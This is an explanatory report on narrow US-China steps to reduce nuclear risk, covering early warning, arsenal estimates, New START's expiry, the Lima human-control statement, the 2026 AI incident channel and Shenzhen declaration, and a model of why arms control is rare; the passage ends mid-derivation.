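# Narrow first steps on nuclear and AI-related nuclear risk between the United States and China

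## Nuclear risk reduction, arms control and how a war could start by mistake

Nuclear risk reduction means measures that make accidental, mistaken or unintended nuclear use less likely without limiting how many weapons a state has. It is almost the only kind of nuclear diplomacy between the United States and China. No treaty between them limits either country's warheads or missiles. The two governments have taken only small steps since 2023: a statement that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, should control nuclear weapons, occasional notice of a missile test, and a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

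Arms control is more ambitious than risk reduction. It means agreed limits on the number, type or deployment of weapons, usually with verification so that each side can check the other's compliance. In remarks carried by CEPA, a Washington think tank, as he was leaving office, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said arms control concerned how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He described risk reduction as "the whole family of practices around trying to avoid mistakes and miscalculation". Many of those practices are confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually voluntary, that rivals take to inform or communicate with each other to avoid misreading.

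Comparing a cap on warheads with a notice of a missile test shows how different the two approaches are. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, neither country could deploy more than 1,550 strategic warheads, broadly those on long-range missiles and heavy bombers. To comply, a government had to leave missiles partly empty and admit foreign inspectors. China took a much less demanding step in September 2024. It notified the United States, France and some other countries before firing an unarmed DF-31B intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from Hainan island into the Pacific, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the yearly US assessment of China's military. The missile flew about 11,000 kilometres and came down near French Polynesia. Sending the notice did not require China to give up any weapons or disclose how many such missiles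 it owns, but it meant that foreign officers did not have to guess what the launch was. Japan and the Philippines, both much closer to the launch site, received no notice, because voluntary measures reach only the states that the sender chooses to tell.

### From a warning to an order

The mistakes in question happen inside a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures by which it detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and passes orders. The work has four steps:

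1. Detect: satellites and radars pick up something that may be an attack.
2. Assess: officers judge whether it is one, and how large.
3. Decide: whoever holds the authority chooses whether to use nuclear weapons.
4. Transmit: communications networks carry the order to the crews who would launch them.

The early warning system China is building shows how little time leaders would have to respond to an apparent attack. According to the Pentagon, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can detect the missile from thousands of kilometres away, can then corroborate the warning. If it is confirmed, a leader could order a counterstrike before the first incoming warhead explodes. The Pentagon calls this an early warning counterstrike and compares it to what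 the United States calls launch on warning. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so confirming the warning, deciding how to respond and transmitting the order must fit into about twenty minutes, or less if the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

A false alarm begins at the first step, detection, when a sensor registers a launch that never happened, and becomes dangerous if the people at the second step, assessment, believe it. In the best-known case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that a missile had left its silo in the United States, and then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to advise his superiors and reported a malfunction. He doubted that an American first strike would consist of five missiles, he did not much trust the new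 system, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had in fact triggered the alarm. Popular accounts that credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role, since he had no authority to launch anything and officers above him would also have had to accept the warning. Detection failed that night, but an experienced officer caught the error at assessment because he had grounds for doubt and a little time to act on them.

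Even when sensors work correctly, officers can misjudge what they detect and mistake an exercise for an attack. The Pentagon reports that in December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China. They would also have to fire in quick succession in a real counterstrike. For the first minutes, a foreign warning officer sees several large missiles rising together. Only their trajectories or advance notice can show that the launch is an exercise.

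An attack on a shared warning system, one that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, disrupts detection and transmission. In a war over Taiwan that has so far involved only conventional weapons, one side might jam or destroy the other's satellites because they guide ships and aircraft. If those satellites also watch for nuclear launches or carry nuclear orders, the side that loses them is less able to detect an attack or communicate with its nuclear forces. Its officers must then judge whether the loss is a by-product of the conventional war or the start of a nuclear one, with less information than they had before the attack. This scenario is plausible because the Pentagon expects Chinese forces to target satellites with jammers, lasers, cyberattacks and missiles in any conflict with the United States.

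This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe because an act affects the other side in a way nobody intended. Missiles can cause it as well as satellites. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the problem with dual-capable systems, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A state under fire from such a missile cannot tell which kind of warhead it carries. If a state destroys the launchers in a conventional war, it may also destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force, and the enemy may respond as if that force were the target. China's intermediate-range DF-26 is dual-capable, and China added launchers for it in 2025.

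How long a leader can wait before responding to a warning of nuclear attack depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack. A government confident in that ability can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real, while one that fears losing its weapons in the first strike has a reason to launch before they are destroyed. Kristensen and Korda consider the wish to secure this capability perhaps the most important motive for modernizing all nine nuclear arsenals, including China's.

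For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which left little that a false alarm could set off within minutes. That practice may now be loosening. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had deployed a small number of warheads by January 2026, perhaps up to 34. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, very likely to support early warning counterstrikes, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number of loaded missiles in the hundreds. But a loaded missile need not carry a nuclear warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China still stores nearly all its warheads separately, and they doubt that Xi Jinping would hand many over to the military in normal times while he is purging the commanders of its missile force. The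 United States and Russia hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that SIPRI counts as on high alert worldwide, so a launch within minutes of a mistaken warning is still mainly an American and Russian danger. China would share that danger if it mounted warheads on the silo missiles and relied on early warning to protect them.

### Three unequal arsenals

Neither Russia nor China publishes the size of its stockpile, and the last official American figure was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. The usual public reference is the running tally that the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, keeps up to date. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, give these estimates for 2026:

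| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, is the fairest basis for comparison. China's is about a sixth the size of the American stockpile and a seventh the size of Russia's. SIPRI's estimate for China is 620 warheads as of January 2026. Press reports often use its January 2025 estimate of about 600.

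The same analysts produce the SIPRI and Federation figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon's own estimate is similar, with a Chinese stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. But Kristensen and colleagues can reach a total above 600 from observable missiles and launchers only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their 620 must therefore include many warheads made for missiles that China is still deploying. The 620 figure is probably accurate to within tens of warheads at best.

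China's nuclear stockpile has grown quickly but unevenly. The Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s in 2020, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that China then added about 100 warheads a year until production slowed. SIPRI's estimates rose by only 20 warheads during 2025. Such a small change in uncertain figures is weak evidence of a slowdown by itself, but the Pentagon also reports slower production in 2024.

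The US government still projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Starting from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030. That is about four times the rate SIPRI estimates for 2025, though no faster than China was building a few years ago. China probably has enough fissile material, since Kristensen and colleagues judge that existing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads by the turn of the decade, but a much larger force would need new production. They also suspect that the Pentagon made its projection by extending the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line.

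Such forecasts have a poor record, with some too high and others too low. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon counted that year. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double over the following decade, but by its later figures the stockpile roughly tripled in four years.

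President Trump went well beyond any of this in November 2026, when he said of China that "they'll catch us within 10 years", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. To match the current American stockpile by 2036, China would need to add about 300 warheads a year, three times its fastest recent pace. Even the highest Pentagon projection of recent years, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile, and the department has since stopped repeating it.

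### The end of New START and the 2026 review conference

New START entered into force in 2011 and bound only the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also allowed each side 700 deployed launchers (missiles and heavy bombers) and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The deployed totals in the table above exceed 1,550 but do not imply a breach, because the Federation counts bombs stored at bomber bases and the treaty did not.

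The treaty also contained confidence-building measures. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notices of missile launches. Arms control and risk reduction are separate ideas, but governments have often put them in one document, so they can lose both together. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for one more year after the treaty ran out. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records no further American response. The association's December 2026 editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, says Trump turned the offer down. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and by December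 no negotiations on one had begun.

During earlier gaps between US-Russian treaties, talks were under way and a successor was in sight, according to *End of New START*, an analysis from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The analysis also notes that almost every other agreement on nuclear and conventional arms has lapsed or been abandoned, apart from a few limited confidence-building measures. New START's expiry did not change China's obligations, since Beijing has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal.

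One nuclear weapons treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), still binds all three countries. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and commits those that have them to pursue disarmament. Its members normally meet every five years to review progress. The latest conference, held over four weeks in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as had the previous two.

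The drafts show what governments were and were not willing to sign. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, went through four versions, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. The last version dropped calls for a successor to New START and criticism of states that are expanding their arsenals, and it had longer passages on confidence-building, crisis communications and contacts between militaries. This shift towards risk reduction was limited, because the last version also dropped the first draft's references to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces.

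Even this thinner text failed. The immediate cause was a quarrel over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. The American delegate said his government would have joined a consensus on the fourth draft, and he blamed Iran for blocking it. Iran's delegate pointed to the American and Israeli attacks on his country. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure more broadly to a range of disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

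## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, 2023 to 2026

The agreements that the United States and China have reached on nuclear weapons or AI since 2023 are not treaties, and most are recorded only in readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes separately after a meeting. A point that appears in only one government's readout may be only what that government hoped for.

### Talks between officials, 2023 and 2024

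American and Chinese officials last met formally to discuss nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, in Washington. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, led the American delegation, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese one. They did not agree on any text. According to the American account, Stewart asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways of managing strategic risks. The Chinese account was more general and described an exchange of views on a range of subjects, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

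China declined to hold a second round of talks, citing its displeasure at American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced the decision on 17 July 2024 and said the United States was responsible. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example in refusing to discuss arms control because of other disputes.

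China broke no commitment by stopping the talks, since the 2023 meeting had produced none. But both sides lost a regular occasion for the officials who handle nuclear policy to make a proposal and come back for an answer. The Arms Control Association reports that officials still met quietly during 2026, on the margins of multilateral gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Those meetings concerned only the allegations, and the association still dates the last arms control meeting to November 2023.

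Biden and Xi agreed to hold separate talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations held the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carries the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Yang Tao, who headed the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting jointly with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. The Chinese delegation included officials from the ministries for science and industry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. The Americans came from the NSC, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The foreign ministry listed no defence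 ministry on either side, and the reported agenda was AI risk and governance in general.

Both governments called the exchange constructive, but each also reported complaints. China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account includes a promise to carry out what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco, but no new joint commitment and no date for another session.

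### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, for 90 minutes, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before. It came four months after Beijing had announced the end of the arms control consultations, so Xi was evidently willing to endorse a statement about nuclear weapons while his diplomats were refusing to hold talks on them.

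The two leaders committed to little in that sentence, because affirming a need is weaker than promising to act. They did not define control or provide any way to check it, and they addressed only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that might inform that decision.

The idea was American, and two former officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, described its history in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. Vaddi had been the NSC's senior director for arms control. McGuire had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, and then at the White House. The commission's final report in 2021 recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the middle of that year, McGuire proposed that the government promise not to use AI for such decisions. He recalls that Defense Department colleagues found the suggestion odd because they could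 not see why anyone would use AI that way.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, nevertheless included a version. The United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. According to Vaddi, American officials then spent about two years trying to get a similar statement from China.

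They obtained a shorter sentence in Lima. It covers only the decision itself, while the American policy also covers the actions that inform a decision and the actions that carry it out. Vaddi calls the Lima sentence "much simpler" and less expansive, and he declines to call it an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that, in the history of American and Chinese arms control diplomacy, getting "the same sentence on two readouts" counts as a win, and that it shows both countries have the same intent.

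NHPR reported at the time that the two presidents had "agreed", and many later accounts have used the same word. Vaddi's description is more accurate, because an agreement normally has terms that each side can use to judge the other's conduct. As Vaddi points out, judging conduct under the Lima sentence would require knowing how each military is building AI into its forces, which both keep secret.

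Sullivan's case for the statement was also modest. He told reporters in Lima that it was an important first step for two nuclear powers in addressing a long-term strategic risk. He presented the danger as one that would grow over years, which helps explain why the subject was a practical place to start. It was new and important, and neither government had to give up anything it was known to want. The puzzled reaction McGuire met at the Defense Department in 2021 suggests that the American side gave up little by making the promise. How much China gave up is harder to judge, but McGuire considers it rare for Beijing to say anything on nuclear policy, so even an easy statement was a departure. For the same reasons, the statement probably did not change how either country ran its nuclear forces at the time.

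The sentence had little to do with the wider relationship. Xi spent much of his opening remarks at the Lima meeting on technology and criticised American export controls on advanced chips as "small yard, high fences". Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep those controls.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and then Shenzhen. The Beijing summit left little on record about nuclear risk. In a 10 November speech reviewing the year's meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the two presidents with a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which is to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs. Two reports of the speech, Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) and The Straits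 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), mention no nuclear measure from the Beijing meeting. The Straits Times dates the AI incident channel to September.

The channel began as an American proposal. During preparatory talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent's side suggested that the two countries notify each other of significant AI incidents and be more open about them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Bessent and He are economic officials and were preparing a summit at which trade was a main subject. Arms control diplomats had led the 2023 consultations, so the channel came from a different part of each government.

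The White House announced the result late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As ChinaTechNews reports its contents, the two governments agreed to do three things:

- establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents
- establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI
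- hold their next high-level exchange on the subject by November

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government did not adopt the term. Its statement of 26 September referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The name does not affect what the dialogue will do, but the White House reported consent where Beijing had offered only politeness, which is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation of the more important points.

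Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI development under human control. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead. The channel suited both positions because telling another government about an accident does not restrict what companies may build.

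The presidents announced the channel before their officials had settled how it would work, including what would count as an AI safety incident and who would answer a message. Bessent had said that same week that the two sides would discuss communications protocols for such incidents at their next meeting, in Shenzhen.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the new arrangements six weeks later, at the New York anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between "our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also described a direct line on which either country could promptly warn the other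 of a serious incident.

Most of this had not yet happened. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the two countries as establishing the channel. Bessent said only that he expected the exchange of testing practices to happen. He told his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said that their interests would not always coincide. He does not mention nuclear weapons in any of the reports.

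The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, gave a less detailed account. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) uses "artificial intelligence" for Bessent's "SI" and describes the dialogue as meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. It omits the incident channel, the testing of models and the warning about differences. A short news report on a dinner is poor evidence of official policy. Still, the detailed descriptions of the channel have come from Washington, while China has emphasized continued dialogue and human control.

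### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Putin had proposed the meeting in a call with Trump in October, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026), which carries reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. The three-way meeting lasted an hour and a half. Trump also saw Xi alone for about an hour and Putin for 42 minutes.

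The three leaders issued a single text, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). This makes it firmer than the Lima statement, because readers don't have to compare readouts to know what all the governments accepted. In the first three of its four numbered points, the leaders committed themselves to United Nations reform, planned an increase in refined petroleum supplies, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The fourth point addresses nuclear weapons in two sentences.

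In the first of the two, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed those words in 1985, and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including China, affirmed them in January 2022. All three governments in Shenzhen had therefore already accepted the principle, and reaffirming it added no obligation. The principle also forbids nothing specific, since a government can sincerely believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still build weapons to deter one. The 2022 statement did not keep talks going either. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine shortly afterwards, and Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow.

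The second sentence contains the one new promise, that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The verb is fairly strong, since on petroleum they only "plan" to act. But the leaders set no start date or agenda, and they did not say whether ministers, diplomats or military officers would take part, how often they would meet or what they should produce. They did not accept a limit on any weapon or commit to negotiating one.

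The two subjects they chose also exclude the size of their own arsenals. Nuclear risk reduction, by definition, does not address the number of weapons. Non-proliferation is mostly about weapons that other states might acquire, and Trump had come to Shenzhen wanting to discuss how to keep them from Iran. A delegate could try to raise the number of Chinese warheads as a nuclear risk, but nothing in the declaration obliges China to answer.

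The declaration omits two earlier commitments. It does not mention AI, and it does not repeat the Lima sentence on human control, which China and the United States had both published two years before. The omission does not cancel the Lima commitment, but Trump and Xi missed an opportunity to use their first joint nuclear text to replace matching readouts with shared wording and to bring in Russia.

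The three-way format may also make the dialogue fragile. China stopped its talks with the United States because of Taiwan, and the United States stopped its talks with Russia because of Ukraine. Either dispute could also interrupt a dialogue among all three.

The leaders described their purpose differently. Trump said in his televised opening remarks that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons worldwide and the risk of their use. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) mentions preventing proliferation and averting catastrophe in its summary of what Trump said, but not reducing the number of weapons. Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, a long-standing Chinese policy with no deadline. Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration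 set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's remarks did not repeat China's traditional position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control. The omission may matter, but it is not enough to show a change of policy. Trump told Fox News that same morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, the condition still stands. Xi may not have needed to mention it, because the dialogue on offer was not about cuts.

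Daryl Kimball, who directs the association, called the reaffirmed sentence positive but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as a whole as producing agreements to keep talking more than concrete changes. That is a fair description for nuclear weapons, but China had been unwilling to promise talks since July 2024, and it has now done so in writing.

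### Xi's proposal for crisis communication

Xi made a more specific suggestion at the same meeting that did not enter the declaration. He said the three countries should hold regular high-level exchanges, keep channels open at all levels, and set up mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. In the fuller version in TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges*, he argued that disagreements between major powers are inevitable and that, without communication, suspicion spreads and small frictions can grow into large conflicts. The mechanisms would help reduce errors and keep friction from escalating.

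This is close to the American case for confidence-building measures, and it came from the government that had broken off the consultations in 2024. The proposal was general. Xi did not mention nuclear forces in connection with it or say whether he meant new telephone lines, new rules for using the existing ones or regular meetings of officials. He also asked that on sensitive issues, which for Beijing include Taiwan, the three countries communicate in advance, act with caution and not "challenge the red lines of one another". An American official could accept the mechanisms and reject the idea that they depend on American restraint over Taiwan, but the 2024 suspension suggests that China would link the two in a serious dispute.

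It is unclear why the declaration did not include the proposal. As host and chairman, Xi was well placed to press for it. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level, so officials could still take up the proposal.

### Whether the November AI exchange took place

The White House had promised a high-level exchange on advanced AI by November. Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met on 19 November, and their governments again described the conversation differently. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his remarks and Xinhua's version, which does not mention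 military decisions. In Xinhua's version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

Since Lima, officials on both sides have applied the idea of human control to more and more things, but the two governments have not again published the same words:

| Occasion | Who said it | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
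| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi | The development of AI |
| New York, 10 November 2026 | Bessent | AI technology in general |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Bessent, on what both leaders agreed | Military decisions involving AI, above all major military actions |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xinhua, on what Xi told Trump | AI in general |

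The commitment Bessent described would be the broadest of the five if China confirmed it, because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. It is also the least certain, since it rests only on Bessent's recollection in a television interview. The 2024 nuclear statement is still the only one of the five that meets the test Vaddi applied to Lima, which is that the same sentence appears in both countries' readouts.

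On 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of position, as he had resisted guardrails in September. KJZZ reported that the administration had not said what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply.

The promised exchange therefore happened only if the two presidents' own high-level conversation in November counts. No report has surfaced of a separate session of the new dialogue, with delegations, an agenda or a published result. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng before the summit, but afterwards they described a disagreement over farm purchases and rare earth minerals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Officials may have discussed the protocols for the incident channel privately,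 as Bessent had said they would, but there is no public sign that they finished them or that the channel is working.

### What is on the calendar

By early December 2026 there were also no reports of a date for the three-way nuclear dialogue, or of a new round of the consultations that China had suspended. The subject could next come up at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Bessent said in his November speech that Trump and Xi would meet there for the fourth time that year.

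A second meeting of all three presidents is unlikely. The Kremlin announced on 4 December that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov would lead the Russian delegation, and Trump said he did not expect Putin, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Тръмп не очаква Путин в Маями за Г-20* (2026). With Lavrov there, the three governments could agree on a date or name their negotiators, but there is no report that they plan to. The preparations suggest that the summit will focus on other subjects. When the G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October, the American chairman's statement listed energy, food, supply chains and freedom of navigation, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026). Trump and Xi also have a trade truce to extend before it expires on 10 January 2027.

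## The case for starting with narrow measures

Supporters of narrow measures argue that steps such as missile notices and crisis lines make a war by mistake less likely and that both governments could accept them now, though they do not expect these steps to slow China's build-up. Limits on weapons, they argue, face an obstacle that goodwill alone cannot remove. Much of their case depends on that obstacle, because if a cap on warheads were achievable, settling for notices would be a poor choice.

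### What the supporters propose

The day before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, advised readers to keep their expectations modest. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), she proposed judging the meeting by its practical next steps and not by whether it produced a grand bargain. She suggested five:

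- a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, with senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk
- regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which each government examines its own nuclear weapons and the systems around them for risks from AI
- better crisis communication between American and Chinese political and military leaders
- talks on a reciprocal American and Chinese promise to announce ballistic missile tests in advance
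- American dialogues with Russia and with China on strategic stability, including risks from cyber, space and AI systems

A government can carry out a fail-safe review without anyone else's consent, and none of the other steps would remove a weapon. Williams wrote that it would be a significant outcome if the leaders committed to starting dialogues and gave clear directives. In Shenzhen, the leaders made the commitment but published no directives.

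After the summit, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), which ranks a launch notification agreement between the United States, China and Russia among the more feasible short-term options. Launch notification means giving advance notice of missile tests and space launches. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. China also gave notice voluntarily before its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, dates the later test to July and counts it as China's third in the Pacific since the 1980s. Beijing has nevertheless rebuffed calls for a new formal agreement and hasn't promised to keep giving notice.

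ECFR suggests that Britain and France could make agreement easier by taking part. Both already announce their launches voluntarily under the Hague Code of Conduct, an international arrangement on ballistic missiles. ECFR also argues that new risk reduction agreements would count as progress on the Non-Proliferation Treaty duty to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race.

In the online magazine War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan classes the AI incident channel as a confidence-building measure because it would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them or involve verification. She argues that rivals adopted such measures during the Cold War when both wanted to avoid the same outcome, such as a war neither intended.

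Lonergan concedes that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiators may also come to treat the talks as an end in themselves. But she thinks even a measure that fails to deter aggression has some value, because a rival's departure from agreed practice can serve as a warning. If China announced every long-range test for ten years and then fired a missile without notice, American officers would have reason to look more closely at what else its forces were doing.

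### Why limits are hard to agree

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman seek to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals that could reach the same balance of power with fewer weapons would both save money by agreeing to do so. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete. A state can remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors, so they think a full explanation has to include why states keep inspectors out.

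Their answer is that inspectors learn more than they came to find out. An officer who checks that a base holds no banned missiles may also see how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with two states, one that might secretly build weapons and another that monitors it. Under a deal, the first state forgoes the weapons and the second offers better terms in whatever they are disputing. Let *p* be the chance that the monitoring state detects cheating in a given period. Opening more sites to inspectors raises *p*, and the deal must then meet two conditions:

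- **Transparency:** *p* must be high enough that cheating does not pay. Call the lowest such value *L*.
- **Security:** *p* must be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other. Call the highest such value *H*.

A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if

*L* ≤ *H*

When *L* is greater than *H*, any inspection strict enough to catch cheating is also dangerous to the state being inspected. If the monitoring state can already reach *L* with its own satellites and spies, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

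The value of *L* comes from comparing what a cheater risks with what it might gain. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay when

(*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)) × *R* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds within the period, and *R* is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is the expected loss. The cheater forfeits the reward if the build-up succeeds, since the weapons then become known, or if it fails and the monitoring state detects the attempt. The right side is the expected gain minus *k*.

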